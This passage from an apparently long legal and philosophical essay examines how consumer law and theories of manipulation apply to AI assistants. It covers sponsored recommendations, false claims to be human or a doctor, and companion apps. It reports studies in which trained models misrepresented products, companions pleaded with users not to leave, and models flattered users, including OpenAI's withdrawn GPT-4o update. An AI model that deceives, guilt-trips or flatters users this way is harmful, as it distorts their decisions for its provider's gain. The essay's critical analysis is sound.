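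The hardest element to prove may be the effect on the user's decision. The book experiment showed that steering works, but a case about an omission concerns the effect of the missing information. Labels and a warning disclosing the sponsorship made no statistically significant difference to what people chose, so a provider could argue that sponsorship is not material to readers.

A weakness in the argument is that many participants apparently never connected the labels with the advice, so the labelled group doesn't show what well-informed readers would choose. The FTC also presumes that an omission is material if the seller knew, or should have known, that an ordinary consumer would need the information to evaluate the product. In Europe, an authority would not have to prove any effect on decisions if one of the blacklisted practices applied.

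Some providers have promised to keep advertising out of their assistants' advice. When OpenAI announced its first tests of advertising in ChatGPT in January 2026, it said that clearly labeled ads would appear below the answers and would not influence them. The following month, Anthropic announced that its assistant, Claude, would remain free of advertising.

If a provider says that payments don't affect its answers and they do, it has made a false statement about its commitments and motives, so a case against it doesn't have to rely on omissions. A case against a provider that makes no such promise is harder to prove, although the law still requires the provider to identify advertising.

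### A false claim to be human or qualified

An assistant that claims to be a doctor misrepresents the adviser's qualifications. Article 6 lists the qualifications and status of a trader or its agent, and the FTC treats an opinion as deceptive if it misrepresents the qualifications of the person who holds it. Because people can generally rely on experts, the agency usually treats expert opinions as statements of fact. "As a cardiologist, I'd say you're fine" is therefore more than an opinion, and the FTC would consider it material because it concerns health.

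Regulators have acted against companies that marketed AI this way. The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its "robot lawyer" performed as well as a human lawyer, and the company agreed to pay $193,000 to settle. In August 2025, the Texas attorney general began investigating whether Meta and Character.AI had deceptively presented chatbots as mental health tools.

The blacklist also bans falsely posing as a consumer. An assistant that says "I bought this one last year and I love it" seems to do this, and it also implies a product test that never took place.

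A false claim to be human is harder to fit into these tests. If a customer service assistant pretends to be a person called Emma and correctly explains how to return a pair of shoes, the pretence may not change anything the customer does. An effect on a decision is easier to show for a companion app whose subscribers pay because they think they are talking to a person.

Lawmakers have therefore written separate rules. A California law that took effect in 2019 forbids people to use a bot to mislead others about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. But the law requires an intent to mislead, so it might not cover a model that claims to be human without being told to. The EU's AI Act requires providers to design their systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to someone reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. That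 description closely matches the average consumer.

Judging statements by the overall impression they create also keeps these rules from treating fiction as deception. A user who asks an assistant to play a Victorian surgeon isn't misled when it describes its years at the operating table. If the same user later describes real chest pain and asks whether the assistant is really a doctor, the context has changed, and staying in character would be deceptive.

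### A sales pitch that inflates quality

Models may learn to exaggerate without anyone asking them to. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to compete for sales. The models wrote pairs of pitches for electronics from Amazon descriptions, and 20 simulated customers, played by another language model, chose between them. The researchers then trained each model on the pitches that most customers preferred. In a variant, they also trained it to predict what the customers thought of each pitch.

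After training, Llama's pitches beat those of its untrained version in about 56% of comparisons, while Qwen's barely improved. The share of pitches that GPT-4o judged to misrepresent the product rose from 2.28% to between 2.41% and 2.60% for Llama, depending on the training method, and from 0.91% to between 1.27% and 1.43% for Qwen. This happened even though the researchers had explicitly told the models to stay truthful.

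The paper's summary makes the trade-off look neater than it was. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods, and the 6.3% is a gain in win rate, not in units sold. Qwen also misrepresented products more often without selling noticeably better. Human participants preferred the trained Llama's descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, but so few pitches contained misrepresentations that most of this gain must have come from something else, such as a livelier style or exaggerations the judge didn't flag.

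One product in the experiment shows how hard exaggeration is to classify. The original model, either Llama or Qwen, wrote a pitch for a watch case without making any claim about the case's material. After training, one version mentioned "high-quality materials", and another described "soft and flexible silicone", although the product description said nothing about silicone.

"High-quality materials" might count as puffery, vague boasting that consumers don't take seriously. The European directive also allows exaggerations that nobody would take literally. But the FTC acts when people are likely to believe the boast. It rejected the puffery defence of a seller who called a television antenna an "electronic miracle", because the phrase, alongside the seller's grossly exaggerated claims, would make people more inclined to believe that the antenna was better than others. An assistant's praise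 may be even more believable, since it answers a personal question and often appears among accurate specifications.

The silicone claim is more serious, even though the case might be made of silicone. The model had no basis for the claim, and under the FTC's approach that is enough to make an objective advertising claim deceptive. A European authority could ask the seller for evidence and treat the claim as inaccurate if the seller provided none.

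El and Zou's results also show why it matters that neither test requires intent. Nobody told the models to mislead customers, and a law against lying would require showing that someone meant to deceive. A test based on what the pitch leads customers to believe applies equally whether a salesperson or a training process produced the exaggeration.

### When a disclaimer cures a false impression

A disclaimer helps a trader only if it changes what people believe. In several FTC cases, it didn't. Listerine's maker admitted in its advertising that the mouthwash could not absolutely prevent colds, but still promised fewer of them. A supermarket chain put a correction in fine print that hardly anyone would read. The dealer that sold the nearly new cars used contracts stating that credit insurance was optional, but the FTC found that in some cases its salespeople had talked customers into ignoring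 this. Similarly, the bank in *Compass Banca* insisted that it had made the insurance optional.

Encyclopaedia Britannica's salespeople misrepresented why they were calling on people. The FTC considered this deceptive even though customers learned the real purpose before they bought anything, because the false claim had already got the salesperson through the door.

Other disclaimers have worked. In one case, the text of a contest advertisement corrected a possibly misleading headline, because nobody could enter the contest without reading the text. The FTC has also accepted fine print for a qualification of limited relevance. It decided that no added wording could keep the slogan "Instant Tax Refund" from being misleading, but a federal court disagreed.

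European cases also recognise that accurate information can mislead. Hinrichs and De Hert cite *Teekanne*, in which the Court of Justice accepted that a correct list of ingredients might not correct a false impression created by pictures on the packaging. In *Canal Digital*, it accepted that a trader could mislead by overemphasising some of the information, even if all of it was there.

On this basis, a notice at the bottom of the screen saying "AI can make mistakes" probably doesn't stop the claim about the twenty-hour battery from being misleading. The notice applies equally to every answer, so it gives the customer no particular reason to doubt this one. It would help the provider more against a complaint that it had presented its assistant as infallible.

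A "Sponsored" label beside a recommendation is more specific than a page of terms and appears at the right time. But a provider that knows many users fail to connect the label with the advice would struggle to claim that the label corrected their impression. It could put the information into the advice itself: "The publisher pays us if you buy this one, and that's partly why I'm suggesting it." Few users would misunderstand that. Steptoe reads the FTC's 2026 draft as requiring a disclosure to be clear and conspicuous before it can change what users may expect, and a sentence like this is much more likely to meet that requirement than a page of terms.

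A qualification can also change the claim so that it creates no false impression. The FTC generally does not challenge honest opinions if consumers understand their source and limitations. An assistant that says it is guessing from the size of the battery gives such an opinion, provided that it really is guessing on that basis.

### Stricter standards of truthfulness

*Truthful AI* (2021), by Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, proposes a standard for AI systems that doesn't depend on a sale. Under it, systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where the system could feasibly have recognised this. A wrong date for a battle would count if the system could have recognised the problem, even if the date affected no decision. Like the consumer law tests, this standard doesn't require deciding whether a machine intended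 to lie.

In *Do Large Language Models Have a Legal Duty to Tell the Truth?* (2024), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell raise concerns about "careless speech", meaning plausible and confident answers that contain subtle errors, misleading references or biased information. Each error may be trivial, but they argue that over time the errors degrade the knowledge that science, education and democracy rely on. They find that existing EU law imposes only limited duties to tell the truth, mostly in particular sectors. They propose a general duty for providers, with open and democratic processes for making models more truthful.

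Consumer law is poorly suited to this kind of harm. A million slightly wrong answers about history may leave the public worse informed without leading anyone to buy anything. The requirement of a transactional decision, or of materiality, excludes nearly all of these answers.

That requirement also keeps regulators out of many arguments they are badly placed to settle. A battery's life can be measured, but a general duty of truth would also need someone to decide which accounts of a war's causes are acceptable. Evans and colleagues themselves warn that whoever controls the evaluation of truthfulness could use it for censorship or propaganda. A negligence standard reduces the problem, since a provider wouldn't be at fault for taking one side of a genuine dispute, but someone still has to decide which disputes are genuine.

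A rule against false statements can also be weaker than the consumer law tests. The sponsored novel might be as good as the assistant says, and each phrase on the Listerine label could have been defensible on its own. Wachter and colleagues' concern with misleading references and bias covers some of these cases, but a checker that examined an assistant's sentences one at a time would miss most of them.

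An assistant's designer can combine the standards. The consumer law tests could apply to any decision the user is trying to make, not only to purchases, and a rule against negligent falsehoods could cover everything else. Someone who asks whether a chest pain can wait until Monday isn't buying anything, but an answer that left out the warning signs would mislead them about whether they need urgent care.

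## How manipulation relates to broken expectations

An assistant can pressure someone without misleading them. When a companion app answers a goodbye with "Please don't leave, I need you!", the user knows what they are talking to, what it costs and how to close it. A test for misleading statements and omissions therefore covers little of this conduct.

A standard based on reasonable expectations might do better. But defining manipulation as influence that users do not reasonably expect would condemn some influence that is plainly fine and allow some that is plainly manipulative. This definition would be the simplest way to extend the standard, and courts and testers could use the same evidence about users for honesty and for manipulation.

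### Replies to a goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before they leave, which gives the company a chance to try to keep them talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with the wellness app Flourish and in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot. Longer conversations were more likely to contain one.

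The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user in 200 conversations with each app. After four exchanges the researchers sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and two of them classified the reply. Across five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies used emotional manipulation. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. None of the replies from the sixth app, Flourish, were manipulative. Flourish belongs to a public benefit corporation and had no premium add-ons to sell.

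The paper's abstract calls these "real farewells", but only the apps' replies were real. On three of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters at random, so some replies may come from characters whose creators wanted them to be clingy.

To test whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for fifteen minutes with Jessie, an AI companion that ran on GPT-4. Participants then had to say goodbye. Jessie gave one of six replies, after which participants could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent it.

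| Jessie's reply | Average time before leaving | Average messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going" | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| "You're just going to leave? I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
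| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The promise of "one more thing" worked best, though partly because users have to answer to hear what the thing is. When De Freitas and colleagues repeated the test with 1,160 people, it worked as well after a five-minute conversation as after a fifteen-minute one, so it didn't depend on a strong bond.

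The extra messages people sent after a manipulative reply were associated with curiosity and anger, not with enjoyment or guilt. The researchers also read 250 conversations that had continued after such a reply. In about three quarters of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they answered politely. For example, one person whom Jessie had grabbed by the arm suggested talking again "after 8:00 pm EST".

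People who read the replies rated all five as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. Yet the promise of "one more thing", the tactic that kept people longest, did not make them more inclined to quit the app, warn others about it or hold the company liable. A company that tracked only complaints and cancellations would therefore have little reason to drop it.

### Philosophical accounts

Philosophers disagree about what makes replies like these manipulative. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, in *Online Manipulation* (2019), define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. This fits the sponsored novel very well, because most readers could not resist steering they hadn't noticed. It fits the pleading companion badly, because anyone can see what "please don't leave" is supposed to achieve.

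Even if the company is hiding something else, such as its interest in longer sessions, most users could guess at that interest, and learning about it would not make the plea any gentler.

An older idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. Cass Sunstein argues in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015) that an influence is manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage or appeal to people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Much depends on what counts as sufficient, because a cheerful tone and a clear typeface also influence people without giving them reasons. The idea can also miss some manipulation, because manipulators can use good reasons, as Moti Gorin has pointed out. Suppose an assistant has learned that a particular user always gives in at the fifth argument. It could offer five true arguments for an expensive laptop and still be exploiting the user's fatigue.

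In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), Robert Noggle treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. He holds that a belief should fit the evidence, a desire should follow the person's reasons, and an emotion should suit the situation. A manipulator tries to move one of these away from what the manipulator considers ideal. Lying does this to beliefs. Guilt trips and flattery do it to emotions, by making someone feel more guilt or pride than they have reason to feel.

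This account covers most of the farewell replies, but it depends on what the manipulator thinks, and it is hard to say what a language model thinks a user ought to feel. Michael Klenk's alternative avoids this problem. He considers influence manipulative when whoever exerts it chooses it because it works and is careless about whether it reveals reasons to the other person. A company that trains an AI companion to do whatever lengthens conversations fits that description, even if nobody there thought about making users feel guilty.

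Other philosophers treat manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. The manipulator makes refusing unpleasant, for example by sulking, making a scene or nagging for another hour. This is the most natural description of "No, you're not going". But it doesn't cover flattery or secret steering, because pressure only works if people feel it. In later work, Noggle tries to join trickery and pressure by treating both as ways of getting people to make a mistake. Trickery gives them a faulty belief, desire or emotion, while pressure gets them to act against their better judgement.

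None of these definitions depends on what people expect. The definition based on hidden influence comes closest to doing so, since people rarely expect what someone has taken care to hide. But a person can expect in general that an assistant will promote certain books, as the labelled group in the book experiment had reason to, and still not notice when it happens.

### Legal versions

The UCPD keeps pressure apart from deception. Under Article 8, a commercial practice is aggressive if it meets three conditions:

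1. The trader uses harassment, coercion or undue influence, which roughly means abusing a position of power.
2. This significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice or conduct, or is likely to.
3. As a result, the consumer takes a transactional decision they would not have taken otherwise, or is likely to.

Article 9 lists the factors an authority should consider, including the timing and persistence of the practice, threatening or abusive language, obstacles to ending a contract, and whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. In *Orange Polska* (2019), customers had to sign phone contracts while a courier waited at the door. The Court of Justice held that the courier's presence did not make the practice aggressive without further conduct that made customers uncomfortable or confused their thinking, such as a warning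 that they would get worse terms if they delayed.

The blacklist also bans some aggressive practices in all circumstances, and two of them resemble tactics in the farewell study. Traders may not create the impression that consumers can't leave the premises until they have signed a contract. They also may not tell consumers that the trader's job or livelihood is at risk if they don't buy. "I exist solely for you" appeals to pity in much the same way, but that second ban covers only appeals to buy something, so it wouldn't apply to a goodbye.

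The companion's plea would have to pass the general test, and the second condition is the obstacle. In the experiment, the plea kept people an average of 26 seconds longer than a neutral reply did. A court might well decide that this doesn't significantly impair anyone's freedom. A user who hears such pleas every night for a year has a better argument, but nobody has yet measured the effect of hearing them that often.

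The EU's AI Act sets a higher threshold. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate clause covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

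The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. It does not have to be intentional and, according to the Act's preamble, may build up over time. Steering someone to a sponsored novel still falls far below the threshold. Encouraging someone to stop taking their medication could reach it, but a provider might argue that flattery which emerged from training was not "purposefully" manipulative.

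Article 10 of the Digital Fairness Act proposal would forbid traders to design, organise or operate online interfaces in ways "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. The prohibition has no threshold of significant harm. Its wording comes from the Digital Services Act, whose version applies only to online platforms and leaves out practices that the UCPD and the GDPR cover. Article 10 would apply to every trader with an online interface, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog explains.

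The general ban would come with a list of deceptive designs that are always unfair, and the Commission could add to the list without new legislation. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the list includes fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. A companion that pleads three times in a row after a user says goodbye arguably does the latter, while one that says "You're leaving already?" and then stops probably doesn't.

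These rules treat pressure as a problem in itself, so a door-to-door seller who refuses to leave cannot defend the refusal by showing that the householder expected it.

### Is a conversation an interface?

Article 10 applies to interfaces, and the usual examples of manipulative interfaces are on-screen elements such as a pre-ticked box or a hidden button. An AI companion's plea is a sentence that a model has just generated and that designers may never have seen.

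There is a fair argument that the ban still covers a chatbot that makes it hard to say goodbye, because it applies to how a trader operates an interface as well as how it designs one. The Digital Services Act defines an online interface as any software, including apps, and the DSA Observatory (2026) says the same phrase in that Act could apply broadly. De Freitas and colleagues compare a farewell to the button that closes an app. It would be strange to bar a company from hiding that button but let it freely make the goodbye hard to complete.

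The audit supports this argument because the apps produced pleading messages at very different rates, even in fresh conversations. A difference that large probably results from the app makers' choices, even if nobody wrote the individual sentences.

The argument against is that if every sentence is interface design, Article 10 would make the rest of consumer law redundant. A false figure for a laptop's battery life would become a deceptive interface, and the conditions that apply to misleading statements would lose most of their purpose. The proposal's wording also suggests that its drafters see interface design as one kind of conduct among several. Sibony and colleagues summarise Article 29 as banning any conduct, "including interface design", that undermines compliance with the chapter on digital fairness.

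The Commission was more explicit in September 2026, when it proposed the KIDS Act to protect minors online. Roeingh (2026) explains in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that providers of companions and general chatbots that minors can use would have to avoid "design features and system behaviors" that simulate relationships in ways likely to create emotional dependency. This wording may confirm that providers design behaviour, or it may suggest that "design" alone would not have covered it. Roeingh points out that the provision doesn't expressly mention training, which is where much of this behaviour comes from.

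A sensible reading would separate patterns from single replies. If a tester says goodbye to an app 200 times and it responds with a plea to stay 118 times, the provider is operating an interface that makes leaving harder, whereas a single plea would be an odd output. Courts would have to decide the cases in between, but they face similar questions about other products that fail only some of the time.

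The rules on aggressive practices apply to anything a trader does in connection with a sale or service, whether or not it involves an interface, so less depends on the answer. Article 29 could also cover some conversations directly. Article 17 of the proposal would require companies to let users switch off some features that encourage compulsive use, including some AI interactions. An AI companion that begged its user not to switch them off would be undermining that requirement through conversation.

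### Surprises that aren't manipulation

Influence can be unexpected without being manipulative. Suppose a user asks an assistant for a firmer version of a letter demanding that a neighbour move his fence. The assistant reads the attached survey and replies that the fence stands on the neighbour's land. The user, who expected help with the wording, is annoyed and drops the letter. The assistant changed what the user did in a way they neither expected nor welcomed, but it did nothing wrong.

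Sound arguments cause the same difficulty. Someone asks which extended warranty to buy for a washing machine, and the assistant recommends buying none. The warranty costs €120. If one machine in ten breaks down during the warranty period and a typical repair costs €200, the buyer gets back an average of €20. The user had never thought of it that way, but arguments would be of little use if they could properly persuade only people who expected them.

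A defender of the definition could reasonably reply that these users could not predict what the assistant would tell them, but could expect it to influence them by giving facts and reasons. So perhaps manipulation is influence by *means* that users do not reasonably expect. This definition excludes the fence and warranty cases but still includes a recommendation that secretly depends on a commission.

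It is still too broad, though. An assistant that has only ever answered questions might one day, without being asked to, respond to the warranty question with "What would you do if the machine broke next week?" The user realises they could pay for a repair out of savings and loses interest in the warranty. The assistant's question is a new means of influence, but it works by getting the user to think. To exclude this case, the defender has to add that the unexpected means must also fail to engage the user's judgement, and the account then depends mostly on the idea of bypassing reason.

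### Manipulation that people expect

The definition also implies that influence stops being manipulative once people expect it. Suppose someone has used a companion app for six months. The app pleads with them to stay every night, reviewers joke about the pleading, and the app's own description says "she hates goodbyes". The user can predict the plea almost word for word, but they still stay ten minutes longer than they meant to and go to bed irritated.

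Users can expect pressure and still feel it. Most of the people who kept talking to Jessie clearly understood that its messages were meant to keep them there, since they told it again that they were leaving. The experiments covered only a single conversation, and regular users may learn to ignore the pleas. That would make the pleas less effective, but they would still be a dishonest way of asking someone to stay.

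Flattery is a harder case because people may enjoy it as well as expect it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted replies in which the model praised absurd business ideas and supported people who had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thought had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Before the release, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead.

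The April update broke users' expectations by flattering them so much that they noticed, but milder flattery may not break those expectations. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that they missed the older model's warmth, and the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how flattery affects people's judgement. They first compared 11 models with human respondents and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

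The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read an AI's response to it. In the other, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a model that was either sycophantic or not. People who got the sycophantic responses became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. They also rated those responses as better, trusted the model more and were more likely to want to use it again.

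The experiments measured intentions, so we can't be certain that anyone lost a friend, and some participants with real conflicts may have been right not to want to apologise. But Cheng and colleagues also found that the sycophantic model was less likely to mention the other person or consider how things looked to them. This made participants less likely to weigh that person's perspective, even if they might have rejected it after doing so.

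Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) found something similar for politics in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*. Across three experiments with 3,285 people, short conversations with agreeable chatbots made participants' views more extreme and increased their certainty. Participants enjoyed these chatbots more than ones that challenged them, and judged the agreeable ones unbiased and the challenging ones highly biased.

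A defender of the expectations standard can use this last result to reply that users may expect a friendly tone without expecting it to change the underlying assessment. On this view, the flattery they expect is harmless, and the flattery that distorts their judgement does so because they mistake it for a neutral opinion.

Manipulation probably does break many users' expectations, but it may also work on users who expect it. In *Silicon Sycophants* (1997), B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass had people play a guessing game with a computer that praised their contributions. Some participants had been told beforehand that the praise had nothing to do with how well they did, yet they felt about as good about themselves and the computer as those who believed it was sincere. The experiment was small and the computer very simple, but it suggests that flattery can work on people who know it is insincere.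 If an assistant used such praise to sell a writing course to a weak novelist, it would be manipulating the novelist even if the novelist understood the tactic.

### Do entitlements rescue the definition?

A defender can appeal to normative expectations instead of predictions. Manipulation would then be influence that violates what users are entitled to expect. The companion's user predicts the plea every night but is still entitled to leave without one. The weak novelist is entitled to an honest opinion from a system that offers opinions. Nobody is entitled to protection from accurate surveys or good arguments, so the fence and warranty cases are no longer counterexamples.

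This version gives the right answer in all four cases, but it doesn't explain why users are entitled to leave without hearing a plea. The obvious explanation is that the plea exploits their guilt or politeness to override a decision they have already made. That is already a fairly complete account of manipulation, and the entitlement adds nothing to it. The definition is circular if the plea is manipulative because it violates an entitlement, and the entitlement exists because such pleas are manipulative.

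The defender needs another source of entitlements. A provider's promises are one, but they bind only the providers who make them, and the app whose companion "hates goodbyes" has promised the opposite. Legislation is another, and it can settle what a court should do. But Article 8 of the UCPD protects freedom of choice against harassment, coercion and undue influence, so a defender who relies on that entitlement also relies on the law's account of improper pressure.

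The most promising source is the norms of the role the assistant has taken on, as in Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. These norms add to the other accounts. They allow bluffing in poker but not in financial advice. A personal trainer who shouts "Is that all you've got?" is doing the job, while a pharmacist who shouted it at someone hesitating over a packet of vitamins would be bullying them. The words and the feelings they provoke could be the same in both cases, so it would be hard to distinguish them using a definition based only on psychological effects.

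Role norms are too broad to define manipulation, however, because plenty of conduct violates them without manipulating anyone. An assistant that insults its user or reveals a secret has broken a justified expectation, but it hasn't necessarily influenced a decision. The definition could be limited to what users are entitled to expect about influence, but someone would then have to say which of those entitlements matter, which leads back to how people bypass or exploit judgement.

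The other weakness, which Nissenbaum recognises, is that established norms can be bad. Wearing people down is a norm of high-pressure timeshare presentations. A company could similarly create the role of a needy partner and point out that the role requires neediness. The norms of such a role are not enough to explain what is wrong with it.

So the normative definition depends on a separate account of manipulation. This is a serious objection to it as a definition, but much less serious for a practical standard. Applying the standard only requires checking whether the influence works by bypassing or exploiting the user's judgement, and whether the user's request, or a role they knowingly chose, makes that acceptable. The farewell plea fails both tests for an ordinary user of an ordinary companion. The trainer's shouting exploits the client's pride, but it is acceptable because the client knowingly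 hired a trainer.

### Asking to be nagged

Pressure that would otherwise be manipulative can be acceptable if the user has consented to it. Suppose a user asks an assistant to get them running at seven every morning, to accept no excuses, and to make them feel guilty if necessary. The next day the user says they are tired, and the assistant replies that they said the same thing on Tuesday and regretted skipping the run by lunchtime.

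The assistant is using guilt and persistence, the same tactics that made the companion's plea objectionable. But the user chose this pressure in advance to help them act on a judgement they had already made. In Noggle's terms, the nagging pushes the user towards their better judgement, whereas the companion's plea works against people's own decision to leave.

The user gave permission only for pressure about running, so the assistant can't use the same guilt to sell them new shoes. They also didn't ask for lies, so saying "Your doctor will be furious" would be trickery if the assistant knew nothing about the doctor. A person could also agree to be fooled, as some people do when they set their watch five minutes fast, but a provider should need a much clearer request before relying on that agreement.

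When a user who asked to be nagged into running says "stop", the assistant can't reliably tell whether this is the kind of excuse they asked it to ignore or whether they have a good reason, such as a fever. If it gives up too easily, the user misses a run, but never giving up is worse because the user loses control of something that was supposed to help them. The assistant could agree with the user at the start on a way to end the nagging for the day, such as a phrase that always works, and treat any mention of illness or distress the same way.

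Users of AI companions can also consent to pleading. Some want a jealous or melodramatic character, and one who begs them to stay may be part of the story they asked for. But if the user steps out of the story and writes that they really have to sleep now, a further plea puts pressure on a real person. The earlier request doesn't excuse it, because that request covered only the fiction.

Domínguez de Olazábal argues that when people keep using an app because they enjoy it, this is little evidence of whether they want companies to keep testing ways to hold them there. She reports that the Commission considered requiring companies to switch off attention-maximising features by default for everyone, but decided against it partly because this would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Under Article 17, users would mostly have to find the setting and turn these features off themselves.

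Of the respondents to the Commission's consultation who wanted EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred that consumers opt in. The default matters to consent because someone who turns on a setting called "begs me to stay" has asked for the pleading, while someone who never found the setting has only put up with it. Domínguez de Olazábal is right to worry that companies will cite an off switch as a defence.

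## Imbalance of power and the duty of loyalty

A user who never turned off a companion app's pleading may have enjoyed it, or may have found it hard to refuse. Several areas of law give less weight to a person's agreement when the other party held much more power. Their tests depend partly on how the stronger party used its position, so conduct can fail them even if the weaker party expected it.

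### How the law treats unequal parties

Hardly anyone negotiates an assistant's terms of use. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Directive, a term that the consumer could not negotiate is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance in the parties' rights and obligations to the consumer's detriment. In *Aziz* (2013), a Spanish mortgage case, the EU's Court of Justice explained that courts should assess imbalance by comparing the consumer's position under the term with their position under national law without it. They should assess good faith by considering whether a trader dealing fairly could reasonably assume that the consumer would have accepted the term in individual negotiations.

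Suppose a provider's terms state that recommendations may favour companies that pay it. A user negotiating in person might accept this in return for a free service, but probably not for an assistant that costs €20 a month. The provider could reply that paid recommendations are the price of the free version, which has some force because courts can't use the directive to review the fairness of a price that the terms state plainly. The directive also applies only to contract terms, so it doesn't cover a provider that steers users without mentioning it anywhere.

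An imbalance of power can also undermine consent under the GDPR, because consent is valid only if people give it freely. Under Recital 43, consent should not serve as a legal basis where there is a clear imbalance between the person and the organisation, particularly if the organisation is a public authority. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, the Court of Justice held that a company's dominant position does not automatically invalidate its users' consent but is an important factor in deciding whether that consent is valid. Users must be able to refuse data processing that the service doesn't need and still use the service, although the company may, if necessary, charge an appropriate fee for a version without that processing.

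An assistant can gain similar power over a user without dominating its market. After two years of stored conversations, switching to another assistant means explaining one's health, work and family again. If the provider then announces that it will use those memories for sales offers unless the user gives up the memory feature, clicking "agree" is weak evidence of a free choice. Letting users take their memories to a competitor would probably help them more than a clearer notice.

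The UCPD's ban on aggressive practices includes undue influence, which the directive defines as exploiting a position of power over the consumer to apply pressure, even without force or threats, in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission's 2021 guidance gives the example of a trader that detects a teenager's vulnerable mood and times emotional advertisements to match.

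An assistant that remembers a user's dwindling savings arguably has such a position of power, but it is less clear whether the assistant applies pressure. A court used to cases about pushy salespeople might not recognise a soothing line like "Spread the cost over two years and forget about it" as pressure.

American law has a test that requires neither pressure nor deception. Under Section 5 of the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

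1. It causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

A small loss can count as substantial if enough people suffer it. The imbalance of power matters mainly because it affects whether people can avoid the loss, since they can't avoid steering they can't see. In the Stanford University policy brief *Designing Loyalty*, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) note that the FTC has recently used its unfairness powers against manipulative designs and intrusive smartphone apps. They think the conflict between providers' incentives and users' interests could support a similar case over AI agents, which carry out tasks such as shopping.

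A separate American ban on "abusive" practices fits assistants better. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a company acts abusively if it materially interferes with a consumer's ability to understand a term or condition. It also acts abusively if it takes unreasonable advantage of a consumer's lack of understanding, inability to protect their own interests, or reasonable reliance on the company to act in those interests. The reliance test fits the instalment recommendation almost exactly, because the user told an adviser about their savings and relied on the advice, and the provider earned a commission from that reliance. But the ban covers only consumer financial products and services, so it wouldn't apply to the sponsored novel, though it might apply to the instalment plan.

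### Is every user vulnerable?

Consumer law has usually treated most people as average consumers and a few groups, such as children, as vulnerable and in need of extra protection. Natali Helberger, Marijn Sax, Joanna Strycharz and Hans Micklitz challenge this division in *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy* (2022), arguing that vulnerability online depends less on who people are than on their relationship to the company. Because the company designs the environment, watches how people behave in it and keeps adjusting it, it can find or create moments when almost anyone is easy to sway. Helberger and her coauthors call this digital vulnerability and argue that the structural asymmetry between company and user makes every user potentially vulnerable.

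Even an engineer who knows exactly how an assistant's memory works can be vulnerable in some circumstances. At two in the morning, with a broken laptop and an interview the next day, the engineer may accept the same bad instalment plan as anyone else, and the engineer's messages give the assistant enough information to time the offer for that moment.

Helberger and Sax brought this argument to the debate on the Digital Fairness Act in a policy brief with John Albert, published by the DSA Observatory in May 2026. They attribute manipulative design to business models that are built on engagement and made easier to exploit by structural asymmetries of power and information. *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), by the consumer group BEUC, asks lawmakers to update the definition of the average consumer, the law's central figure, and estimates the financial harm from unfair online practices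 at €7.9 billion or more a year.

The Commission adopted only part of this thinking. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog explains that Article 5(3) of the proposal would replace "infirmity" with "disability" in the UCPD's list of vulnerabilities and add "any specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. Under the new wording, a situation can make someone vulnerable, but not everyone counts as vulnerable, and a court might well decide that a broken laptop and a late night aren't grave enough.

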